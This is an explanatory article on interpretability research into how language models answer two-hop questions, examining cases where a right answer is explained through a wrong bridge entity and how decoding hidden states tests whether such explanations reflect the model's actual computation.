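# Right Answers through Wrong Intermediate Entities in Language Models

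## Two-hop questions, bridge entities and hidden states

A language model can answer a question correctly and then explain the answer with a wrong fact. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model is asked for the home country of the company that made a video game. The model correctly answers "Japan", but its explanation names Square Enix as the company, while the dataset lists Nintendo. The answer is still correct because both companies are Japanese. Square Enix also appears in the numbers the model computes while processing the question, so the model may not have simply made up the name afterwards.

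The quality of this explanation depends on what the model did between reading the question and printing "Japan". Researchers have studied this intermediate processing mostly with two-hop questions.

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer. Bhan and colleagues use the example of what country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. One fact links *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman, and another links Bergman to Sweden. Researchers write each fact as a triple of object, relation and object, here (Persona, director, Ingmar Bergman) and (Ingmar Bergman, country, Sweden), or in general (o1, r1, o2) and (o2, r2, o3). The question gives o1 and the two relations, and the answer is o3. The object that the two triples share, o2, is the bridge entity, or bridge, which the question doesn't name.

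With this notation, r1 applied to o1 must give exactly one object. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function and write the whole question as r2(r1(o1)). But a song can have several singers, and a game several companies behind it. Yang and colleagues tried to keep only facts whose object is the sole one or the best known, but they concede that "sole" is hard to guarantee in practice. The bridge that a dataset records as correct (the reference bridge) therefore reflects someone's choice.

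### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and LLaMA 3 70B has 80.

Each layer does two things to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

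new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector is therefore a running total, called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. To produce the next token, the model converts the last token's hidden state at the top layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

When a model answers a two-hop question, information within one run moves up the layers and forward along the text, never back down. If the first word it prints is "Sweden", it has to do any working-out of Bergman in a single pass up the layers. A model that identifies Bergman in layer 20 of 32 has twelve layers left to find his country, and it can't use whatever the lower layers store about him. Writing "the director is Ingmar Bergman" first avoids the problem, because the name then goes back in at the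 bottom layer as ordinary text. Researchers call written steps like this chain of thought, and unwritten ones latent reasoning.

A self-explanation looks much like chain of thought, but the model writes it after answering, so it can't have helped to produce the answer. Bhan and colleagues use this predict-then-explain set-up. Their model writes the explanation in fresh runs, given the question and its own answer, so it could work backwards from "Sweden" to a plausible reason, or it could report the bridge it actually computed. The text looks the same either way, which is why researchers examine the hidden states.

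### The search for an unwritten bridge

Does a model that writes no steps compute a bridge entity, or has it just learned to associate *Persona* directly with Sweden? The work that defined this question dates from 2024 and uses models that are now old.

Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 at three sizes on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To measure the first hop, they took the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", converted it into vocabulary probabilities as though it came from the top layer, and recorded the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They called this the entity recall score. Then they changed the phrase so that it no longer referred to him, by swapping either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of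 'Superstition'"), and counted how often the original phrase scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

The relation swap is more informative than the song swap because it keeps the song in place. Changing the song could lower the recall score merely by removing the word "Superstition", which is associated with Stevie Wonder whether or not the question is about a singer.

The second hop needed a different test, because recalling Stevie Wonder is no proof of using him. Yang and colleagues compared the model's output for the two-hop prompt with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is

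−½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

where p2 and p1 are the two output distributions and H is cross-entropy, so that a higher score means more similar outputs. They then nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and checked whether consistency rose with it. If it did, more Stevie Wonder inside the model made the two-hop answer more like the answer to the direct question. A randomly initialised model passed this test half the time, as it should.

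| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity (such as the song) swapped | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| First hop, relation swapped | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Evidence for the first hop gets clearer as the model grows, but evidence for the second does not. In the 7B model, both hops passed for 46% of prompts when the entity was swapped and 38% when the relation was swapped, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues call the evidence for the first hop substantial and the rest moderate. That seems fair, though "moderate" may be generous, since the tests count only the direction of a change and score a tiny increase the same as a large one. But the tests also examine one layer and one token position at a time, so they may miss reasoning that spreads over several.

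The results also vary widely around the averages, depending on the prompt type. The evidence was strong for up to 23% of prompt types. The abstract says the pathway is used in more than 80% of those prompts, but the threshold was 0.8 for each hop, which comes to 0.64 for the two together. Questions about the national anthem of the country that a given president leads met the threshold at every model size, while other types showed almost no evidence of the pathway.

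The second-hop test compares the model's answers with each other, not with the correct answer. A model that is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother still passes if it gives the same wrong name both times.

Later the same year, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, investigated which layers perform each hop. They built 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families on them. For each model, they removed queries it could answer with part of the question missing ("The spouse of Imagine is"), to exclude shortcuts from subject to answer. They then compared queries the model got right with queries it got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a decoding method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has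 the model generate text from it.

Biran and colleagues could decode John Lennon, or the corresponding bridge entity in other questions, at the last token of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. Among correct answers, the bridge entity first appeared on average around layer 9 of 32 in LLaMA 2 7B and layer 27 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. The final answer, Yoko Ono, emerged at the last token of the prompt in later layers, around 16 and 31 in the same two models. It could be decoded there in 71% to 86% of the queries that the models got right. At least one of three methods detected information passing from the first of these tokens to the second, mostly in the middle layers, in 71% to 97% of cases.

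This looks like the first hop followed by the second, in the order a person would take them, but the failures complicate that picture. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge was decodable in 46% of the queries the model got right and 46% of those it got wrong, and in Pythia 6.9B it was slightly more common among the wrong ones. So a model can encode the correct bridge and still miss the answer. Biran and colleagues suspected that the bridge sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers may lack the fact needed for the second hop. The bridge appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models, though in LLaMA 2 7B only by a fraction of a layer.

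Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching. They took a hidden state from a higher layer, put it back at the same token in a lower layer, and let the run continue from there, so the model passed through some of its layers a second time. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, but a query counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model offers 496 such pairs. Nobody could know in advance which pair to use, and the researchers say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions. It does show that the missing fact was often somewhere in the model and that a second pass could bring it out.

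*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether latent reasoning proceeds hop by hop through the layers, and what else could support it if it does not. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between knowing two facts and combining them, with higher layers often failing to use a correctly retrieved bridge entity.

The clearest evidence that latent two-hop reasoning occurs comes from training models on invented facts, which can't have appeared in their earlier training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A memorised link from subject to answer can't explain that success, but the failure with two invented facts suggests that the ability may not be general.

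### Two-hop answers without written reasoning in 2026

Current models' accuracy on two-hop questions depends heavily on the model and the kind of question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered 19 or 20 of the 20 questions correctly for each hop alone, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions on the first phrasing. A typical mistake was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

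How well models combine two facts also depends on the type of bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models of 2024 could combine the facts without writing out the intermediate step 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The bridge in the Nintendo question is a game company, so no figure from that test applies directly to it.

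*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested large open models on 637 questions, such as which letter comes last in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, and allowed no written reasoning. DeepSeek V3 got 61% right and Kimi K2 got 69%. The second hop is spelling rather than recall, so these are not quite *Persona* questions. With meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, accuracy rose to 70% and 75%. The filler adds no information, but it gives the model more token positions to compute in. The researchers could also read intermediate values out of the residual stream at those positions.

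The newest closed models appear to go well beyond two hops. An informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included a question asking which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts with no reasoning tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was right 30% of the time. The tester roughly estimated that, when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. The evidence is limited to 24 hand-written prompts, and a model can sometimes reach such an answer without taking every step. Still, it would be a mistake to treat LLaMA 2's weak second hop as a limit on language models in general.

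The models in which Bhan and colleagues looked for wrong bridges got most of the Wikidata questions from *Hopping Too Late* wrong, whatever bridge they named afterwards. Gemma 2 answered 7.1% correctly with 2 billion parameters and 22.3% with 27 billion, and Mistral 7B answered 21.2% correctly. These are shares of all questions, including those where the model lacked one of the two facts, so they aren't comparable with the composition rates above.

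## How a wrong bridge can give the right answer

A model can reach the right answer through a wrong bridge w if the second relation, r2, gives the same result for w as for the reference bridge b, so that r2(w) = r2(b). This often holds for "country of", because thousands of companies share a country. A model that confuses Nintendo with Square Enix can still answer "Japan". It hardly ever holds for "father of", because only siblings share a father.

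In an example from Bhan and colleagues, where the relation is "father of", the model's explanation reaches the right answer through a wrong bridge only by making a second error that cancels the first. Asked for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, the model correctly answers William Chomsky. Its explanation wrongly names her husband as Morris Halle, a linguist who worked with her actual husband, Noam Chomsky, and then wrongly gives Halle's father as William Chomsky. The Square Enix explanation reaches the right answer without a second error because Square Enix really is Japanese.

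If the model had worked forward from Halle, it probably would not have arrived at William Chomsky. The decoder also found Noam Chomsky, not Halle, in the model's hidden states. The model probably reached the answer some other way and then fitted an explanation to it. It therefore helps to check whether an explanation's claim about the wrong bridge is true. If it is, the model could have reached its answer through that bridge; otherwise, the explanation needs a second mistake to lead to the right answer.

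### The odds of a coincidence

How often would an unrelated wrong bridge lead to the right answer? Suppose that 40% of the companies in a dataset come from one country, 20% from another, 10% from a third, and 3% from each of ten more. These numbers, and the others in this calculation, are purely illustrative. If the right company and the wrong one are independent draws from this dataset, the chance that both come from the first country is 0.4 × 0.4. The chance that they share any country is the sum of the squared shares:

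c = 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 10 × 0.03² = 0.219

So an unrelated wrong bridge gives the right country 21.9% of the time.

Now suppose that the model gets the first hop right 60% of the time and the second hop right 90% of the time, whichever company it starts from. It reaches the right answer through the right bridge in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of questions, and through a wrong bridge in 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.219 = 7.9%. Of all its right answers, 7.9 / (54 + 7.9), or about 13%, come through a wrong bridge. (This leaves out cancelling errors like the one in the Chomsky example.)

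The 90% makes no difference to this result, because it appears in every term and cancels. If a is the accuracy of the first hop, the share of right answers that come through a wrong bridge is

(1 − a)c / (a + (1 − a)c)

The share of right answers that come through a wrong bridge depends on how often the model gets the bridge wrong and how often a wrong bridge gives the same answer as the right one. If the relation is "father of" and the 1,000 possible bridges form 500 pairs of siblings, only one of the 999 wrong bridges has the right father. With the same 60% accuracy on the first hop, fewer than one right answer in a thousand would come through a wrong bridge.

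The risk also varies between questions with the same relation. About 21% of right answers come through a wrong bridge when the answer is the country with 40% of the companies, but only 2% do when it is one of the 3% countries. A dataset full of questions about American or Japanese companies will therefore produce more of these cases than one with a more even mix. Bhan and colleagues let each answer appear at most 15 times in their sample, partly to avoid too many country questions, which probably reduced these coincidences.

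Treating errors as unrelated probably makes the estimate too low. A model that can't recall who made a Japanese console game is more likely to name another Japanese game company than a Swedish furniture maker, because much of what it learned about the game, such as its console and designers, is also associated with other Japanese game companies. If half of the model's wrong bridges come from the right country and the other half are unrelated, the chance of a match rises from 21.9% to about 61%.

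| Accuracy of the first hop | Wrong-bridge share of right answers, unrelated errors | Wrong-bridge share, half of errors from the right country |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 60% | 13% | 29% |
| 30% | 34% | 59% |

The Square Enix example isn't evidence that wrong bridges tend to be companies from the right country, because Bhan and colleagues chose it from cases where the final answer was right. Any wrong bridge that leads to "Japan" has to be Japanese. A fair test would be to ask a model for the makers of many games and count how many of its wrong replies name a company from the right country.

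Resemblance also helps only if the entities match on the second relation. Halle and Noam Chomsky were both linguists at MIT and wrote a book together, so a model might plausibly confuse them, but those similarities don't give them the same father. If the question had been where Carol Chomsky's husband worked, mistaking him for Halle would still have led to the right answer, MIT.

### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

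Even before the research on hidden states, there was evidence that systems give right final answers while getting intermediate questions wrong. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, split 1,000 two-hop questions into their two parts and put each part separately to three specialised systems (DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA). These systems looked for answers in ten Wikipedia paragraphs supplied with each question, two of them relevant and eight included as distractors.

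When the systems answered a two-hop question correctly, they failed at least one of its two parts 50% to 60% of the time. Some of those failures were on the second part, which doesn't test knowledge of the bridge. They got the first part, which asks for the bridge, wrong 39% to 44% of the time.

These figures are based on exact matches with the expected wording, so a system that replied "the company Mondelez International" instead of "Mondelez International, Inc." was marked wrong. When Tang and colleagues also accepted close matches, the share of right final answers with a wrong bridge fell but was still large, at between 27% and 32%.

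Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, did a similar test with large language models. They rewrote 300 Wikipedia passages with invented names and facts, and wrote new questions about them, to keep the models from answering from memory. They then checked 20 right answers from GPT-4, and about four rested on wrong sub-answers. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The 20 answers apparently came from four-hop questions, which have three bridges to get wrong instead of one.

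Their results on 300 two-hop questions are more informative. The last column below is calculated from the two studies' published exact-match percentages.

| System | Study | Two-hop questions answered correctly | Share of these with a wrong first sub-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | Tang and colleagues | 58% | 44% |
| DecompRC | Tang and colleagues | 63% | 39% |
| CogQA | Tang and colleagues | 53% | 39% |
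| Gemini Pro | Wu and colleagues | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 | Wu and colleagues | 31% | 35% |
| Bing Chat | Wu and colleagues | 42% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | Wu and colleagues | 44% | 14% |
| o1-preview | Wu and colleagues | 54% | 11% |

In Wu and colleagues' test, models that answered more two-hop questions correctly generally had wrong bridges behind a smaller share of their right answers. That fits the calculation above, where the share falls as the first hop gets more accurate. But all of these models are old, and the two studies used different questions, so the table is a poor guide to current models.

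A wrong sub-answer also doesn't prove that the system reached its final answer through the wrong bridge. One of Tang and colleagues' questions asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days*, and the answer is 1999. A system gave the right year, but when asked only for the film, it named *True Lies*. It can't have got 1999 from *True Lies*, which came out in 1994 and isn't connected to the band's song in the supplied paragraphs. Tang and colleagues think the system found a year near the words "Guns N Roses" without needing to identify the film.

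A model can also bypass the bridge when the two relations combine into one familiar fact. *Back Attention* (2025) uses the prompt "Mozart's mother's spouse is", whose answer is Leopold. He was also Mozart's father, so a model could answer "Leopold" without identifying the mother. If it then named the wrong woman as the mother, it would seem to have reached the right answer through a wrong bridge, even though it hadn't used the bridge.

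A simple way to rule out many of these cases is to ask the second question about the wrong bridge. If a model names Square Enix as the maker, a tester can ask it which country Square Enix comes from. The answer "Japan" shows that the model could have reached the right answer through Square Enix, but doesn't show that it did. Tang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues didn't run this check. Their second sub-questions already contained the reference bridge.

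### More recent behavioural evidence

Tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models including DeepSeek-R1 and found that right final answers came almost exclusively from reasoning in which every hop was correct. Reasoning that got only some of the hops right rarely led to the right answer. A wrong bridge therefore seems much less likely to lead to a right answer when the model writes out its steps. But how often errors cancel or coincide depends on the relations in the questions, so this result may not apply to a set of questions about countries.

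*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 967 four-hop questions. One asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-member committees can be formed from seven people. The intermediate answers are Bernard Shaw, Ireland and 35, and the final answer is Fine Gael. A model that attributed *Candida* to another Irish playwright would still get to Ireland and could then answer the question correctly.

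Gu and colleagues also asked the four steps separately and grouped the questions by how many steps the models got wrong. Even when all four steps were right, the models answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning. Their published averages allow a rough estimate of how many right answers came with a wrong step:

- GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged about 50% on the full questions without written reasoning.
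- The models got the fourth step wrong about 28% of the time even when given the correct earlier answers, so they can have got all four steps right on at most 72% of questions.
- At 60% accuracy, those questions account for at most 43 of the 50 percentage points.

The other 7 points, or about one right answer in seven, must have come with at least one wrong step. This is only a rough minimum, because the averages may cover slightly different sets of models.

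This result is also weaker evidence about bridges than it may seem. The fourth step, which the models failed most often, produces the final answer, not a bridge. The questions were also multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time. With so few possible answers, a model can easily get even a "father of" question right despite a wrong bridge.

Bhan and colleagues use the label "alternative reasoning pathway" when the model answers correctly, its explanation names a bridge other than the reference bridge, and the decoder also finds the named bridge in the hidden states. Whether the label fits a given case depends partly on whether the reference bridge is correct.

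### Wrong by what standard?

A model might name Square Enix where the dataset lists Nintendo for several reasons. Both companies may be valid answers. For example, Square Enix developed *Octopath Traveler* and Nintendo published it outside Japan, so either could count as the company behind the game. The dataset may also be outdated or wrong, or the model may be wrong about who made the game.

It is sometimes unclear whether a bridge is wrong. Square made *Final Fantasy VII* in 1997 and merged with Enix in 2003 to form Square Enix. Naming "Square Enix" as the game's maker could be right or wrong, depending on whether the question is about the company at the time or its successor.

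Bhan and colleagues tried to limit this problem by removing questions whose relations were subjective, such as "the most notable work of", or had many possible answers, such as "the work that features". This helps, but a filter on relations can't catch a wrong entry for a particular game.

Asking the first hop alone shows whether the model has a false belief. A researcher can ask which company made the game, without mentioning countries, and check the reply against the game's credits or another source outside the dataset. It's better to ask several times, in different words, and to allow more than one company in the answer.

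| The model's answer when asked for the maker alone | What the game's credits show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only Square Enix | Only Nintendo | The model has a false belief |
| Only Square Enix | Only Square Enix | The dataset is wrong or out of date |
| Square Enix, or both companies | Both companies | There are two valid bridges |
| Only Nintendo | Only Nintendo | The model knows the maker, and the error arose in the two-hop question or the explanation |

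A model that correctly names Nintendo when asked directly, as in the last row, has no false belief about the maker, even if its explanation for "Japan" named the wrong company. It might have retrieved the wrong company while answering the two-hop question, or made the mistake only when writing the explanation.

Models often know both facts without combining them, so a model that says "Nintendo" when asked directly may not have used Nintendo to get to Japan. A false belief about Square Enix likewise doesn't show that the model used Square Enix.

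One of Bhan and colleagues' two examples of the alternative reasoning pathway shows how uncertain the labels can be. The model answers "USA" and names Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, as the bridge. The decoder also finds Omidyar in the hidden states, and the caption says this bridge is correct. Under the researchers' definitions, a right answer with a correct bridge that the decoder also finds is a "reliable oracle", which is a different category.

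The first version of their paper used Omidyar to illustrate the reliable oracle, with "The United States" as the answer. The later version therefore seems more likely to have put the example in the wrong category than to have the wrong caption. The second relation can also be ambiguous. Omidyar was born in Paris and is an American citizen, so "country of" could mean France or the United States.

One misplaced example doesn't show how common such errors are. But even a low error rate could affect the alternative pathway category, which contains only 5% to 8% of right answers, depending on the model. In Gemma 2 27B, it contains 6.4% of right answers, while the reliable oracle category contains 62.4%. If one in fifty true reliable-oracle cases were misclassified as alternative pathway cases, they would make up about a fifth of that category.

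Human checks can reduce the problem. Gu and colleagues had ten students check every sub-answer in their test questions against Wikipedia, which took about 300 hours. They kept 967 of 1,172 candidate questions, rejecting about one in six. That isn't an error rate for Wikidata, because a language model had written many of the sub-questions and some failed for reasons such as weak answer options. But it suggests that questions built automatically from a database need checking before anyone treats a mismatch as the model's mistake.

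Wu and colleagues supplied a passage with each question, which gives a clearer standard for judging the bridge. It is right if it agrees with the passage, even if the passage is fiction. The questions themselves can still be faulty. GPT-4 rated a sample of the two-hop questions and judged that 94% could be answered from the passage. The remaining 6% equals the share of all two-hop questions that GPT-4 got right despite a wrong first sub-answer. The two groups may not overlap at all, but faulty questions could account for much of an effect this small.

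### Whether a false bridge does any harm

If the reference is correct and the model really does represent Square Enix as the maker of a Nintendo game, is "Japan" just a lucky answer? Philosophers have debated the similar question of whether a person can know a conclusion they inferred from a false premise.

Ted Warfield (2005), in *Knowledge from Falsehood*, argued that a person can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise. In one of his examples, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so there are only 52. His premise is false, but it seems odd to deny that he knows he has enough handouts.

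Martin Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, agrees that people in such cases can have knowledge but denies that it comes from the false premise. On his view, the speaker who miscounted also believes, even if he never puts it into words, that there are roughly 53 people in the room. That belief is true, and by itself it supports his conclusion that he has enough handouts.

Warfield and Montminy disagree about which belief supports the conclusion, and the same question arises for the model. "Square Enix made this game" is false, but "a Japanese game company made this game" is true and is enough to answer "Japan". If the model represents that more general fact and uses it, the wrong name is incidental, much like the miscount in Montminy's account. If it gets to Japan only by looking up where Square Enix comes from, the false premise supports the answer, as Warfield thinks a false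 premise can.

The words "Square Enix" in a decoder's output can't show which of these happened. The same hidden state can carry both the company's identity and the attribute it shares with Nintendo. A decoder might turn a vector that mostly represents "Japanese game company" into the name of a well-known one. Distinguishing the identity from the attribute requires an intervention that changes one without changing the other.

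The handout example also differs from a lucky guess because the speaker could have miscounted by ten or twenty people and still been right about the handouts. A model's answer is safe in the same way if the other mistakes it might easily have made would also have led to Japan. If it tends to confuse Nintendo only with Sega, Capcom and Square Enix, it will answer "Japan" every time. If it's just as likely to name the French company Ubisoft or the American company Electronic Arts, getting the country right was partly luck.

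The collision rate from earlier can therefore measure how lucky a right answer is, provided it is calculated from the mistakes that a particular model is likely to make. A rate of 21.9%, as with unrelated companies, would mean that most mistakes lead to a wrong answer. A rate close to 100% would mean that the model reliably gets the country right even when it gets the company wrong.

That reliability is limited to the question asked. "A Japanese game company" is enough to answer "Japan", but not to say who founded the company. Bhan and colleagues use this idea in one test, where they change the second relation, for instance from the home country of *Persona*'s director to the name of his father. They expect right answers with a wrong bridge to become wrong more often than right answers with the correct bridge.

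## What decoding a bridge from hidden states shows

When Bhan and colleagues gave a decoder one of the model's hidden states, it wrote "Square Enix", and they conclude that the model represented Square Enix. The decoder in their study is the same language model, so the name could have come from the hidden state, from what the decoder learned about the game in training, or from chance.

### How Patchscopes and SelfIE work

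Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, decode a hidden state by inserting it into a second prompt and letting a model continue the text. For the video game question, the steps would be:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one token and one layer, such as the last token of the game's title at layer 9.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x", and encourages the model to describe whatever the placeholder stands for.
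3. Run the model on the second prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the run continue from that layer and read what the model writes.

If h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at token i and layer ℓ of the first run, and h*(i*, ℓ*) is the placeholder's hidden state in the second, the third step is

h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

The function f converts the state if the two runs use different models. When they use the same model, f usually leaves it unchanged.

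The second prompt in *Layer-Order Inversion* lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder. The model tends to continue the pattern by describing the inserted hidden state as the fourth item. SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced in 2024, follows the same basic steps.

Yang and colleagues' method of converting a hidden state directly into vocabulary probabilities gives single tokens and mostly fails in the lower layers. Patchscopes gives whole phrases and works in lower layers, but its readings there may be temporary. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, they got Great Britain first, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. The early readings seem to be based on the word "Great" alone. A wrong company decoded from a low layer could likewise disappear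 a few layers later.

In the 2026 version of their study, Bhan and colleagues use Patchscopes on the last token of the question's subject. For each Gemma model, they take the hidden states from seven layers and insert each one separately at layers 3 and 4 of the second run, which gives 14 readings per question. They count the stated bridge as decoded if it appears in any reading. They also describe stricter rules, such as requiring the name in every reading, but the published categories use the lenient rule.

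### How many matches could be chance

A decoder with 14 attempts might mention the right company by luck. Gemma 2 9B named a wrong bridge, or none, in 25.9% of its right answers. The decoder found the wrong bridge in 6.8% of right answers, the cases labelled "alternative reasoning pathways". That is about 26% (6.8 / 25.9) of the bridges it could have found.

If each reading has the same chance p of containing the name by luck, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)^14. Setting this to 0.263 gives p ≈ 2.2%. So if only one reading in 46 mentioned the right name by luck, chance alone would account for all the alternative pathways in the 9B model. That rate is easy to reach, because a decoder that has picked up only that the text concerns a Japanese console game will often mention a game company, and there are few famous ones. A prompt that has just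 described Samsung may make company names even more likely.

But the readings are far from independent. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information. In the Carol Chomsky example, Bhan and colleagues print seven readings. The first three are the same sentence, "Noam Chomsky is a renowned American linguist and philosopher", and the last two are both "A generative grammar".

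Bhan and colleagues also varied the number of hidden states they decoded, and the share of stated bridges they found differed by only about 10% between a single state and the full set. If the readings were independent, the difference would be much larger. The decoder found the stated bridge, right or wrong, in about 61% of the 9B model's right answers, and 14 independent readings would reach that share if each succeeded only about 6% of the time.

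This makes luck a less likely explanation, because repeated readings give fewer independent chances to produce the name. For luck to explain the result, each attempt would need a 14% chance of naming the right company if the 14 readings amount to two separate attempts, or a 26% chance if they amount to one.

The table compares how often the decoder found different kinds of stated bridge. The percentages are calculated from the category shares that Bhan and colleagues report for 2026.

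| Model | Right answer, correct bridge | Right answer, wrong or missing bridge | Wrong answer, wrong or missing bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 26% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80% | 29% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 17% | 12% |

Pure luck should produce about the same rate in the last two columns if the questions are similar. In the Gemma models, the decoder found wrong bridges more often when the answer was also wrong, as expected if some of the wrong bridges are real, since a wrong bridge usually leads to a wrong answer. This evidence is weak because the two groups contain different questions. The share of explanations that name no bridge could also differ between the groups, which would change the rates because those explanations can never match. In Mistral, the decoder found wrong bridges more often when the answer was right.

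Another result gives a rough upper limit on lucky matches. Bhan and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 27B on Socrates, the set of questions that Yang, Kassner and colleagues built to exclude shortcuts. Among the wrong answers there, the decoder found the stated bridge only 7.6% of the time, compared with about 60% on the Wikidata questions. That 7.6% includes any lucky matches, so luck can't have produced a match for more than about 8% of the wrong answers on Socrates. If the names in the Wikidata questions are no easier to match by chance, luck would explain only some of the 29% in the table. But they may well be easier, because a few famous companies could account for many of the bridges.

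### A control for lucky matches

To measure how often a wrong bridge appears in the readings by chance, a researcher could take each question with a wrong stated bridge and search its 14 readings for wrong bridges of the same type from other questions. If the model wrongly names Square Enix in its explanation, the comparison names would be game companies that it wrongly named for other games. The matching rule would have to stay the same, and the comparison names should be about as famous as the stated bridge.

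If c is the rate at which these other names match, and luck works in the same way for all questions, the share of wrong bridges that the decoder found for some better reason is

(0.263 − c) / (1 − c)

The share of right answers that the 9B model reaches through alternative pathways would fall from 6.8% to about 5.8% with c at 5%, and to about 2% with c at 20%.

Bhan and colleagues report no control of this kind. *Layer-Order Inversion* does warn that decoding from low layers can give almost random text, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities and may match a bridge by coincidence. To reduce this noise, the paper measures how similar each reading is to the original question and, in the strictest versions, discards the least similar 90%. This filter should remove a stray mention of Paris when the question is about a game, but it's much less useful against a stray mention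 of Sega, since text about another game company also resembles the question.

The definition of the alternative pathway also doesn't require the reference bridge to be absent from the readings. The 14 readings for a question could mention both Square Enix and Nintendo, and the case would still count, even though readings that name both companies would be poor evidence that the model had settled on the wrong one. Such cases may not be rare. In the 9B model's right answers where the stated bridge was wrong or missing and the decoder didn't find it, the decoder found the reference bridge 22% of the time.

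### Two versions, two sets of results

Bhan and colleagues used SelfIE in the first version of their study, published in June 2025. They called the same category "being biased" and found it in 6.5% of right answers from Gemma 2 2B but only 0.7% from Gemma 2 9B. The 2026 version used Patchscopes, new prompts and a new sample of questions, and the figures were 8.1% and 6.8%. The 9B figure rose almost tenfold, which nearly closed the gap between the two models.

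| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative pathways among right answers, 2025 | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Alternative pathways among right answers, 2026 | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| Wrong or missing bridges that the decoder found, 2025 | 43% | 2% |
| Wrong or missing bridges that the decoder found, 2026 | 19% | 26% |

The five categories in the 2025 figures should cover every right answer exactly once, but they add up to 71.8% for the 2B model and 104% for the 9B model. They also conflict with another result in the same version, in which 91.3% of the 2B model's right answers have a correct stated bridge. That leaves at most 8.7% with a wrong one, while the categories imply 15.2%.

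The two numbers that matter most here may still be right. Adding the "being biased" cases to the cases with a correct decoded bridge gives 25.2% and 29.2%, the same totals that Bhan and colleagues report elsewhere for explanations that match the hidden states. The errors could be in the other categories, which would change the last two 2025 percentages in the table but not the first two.

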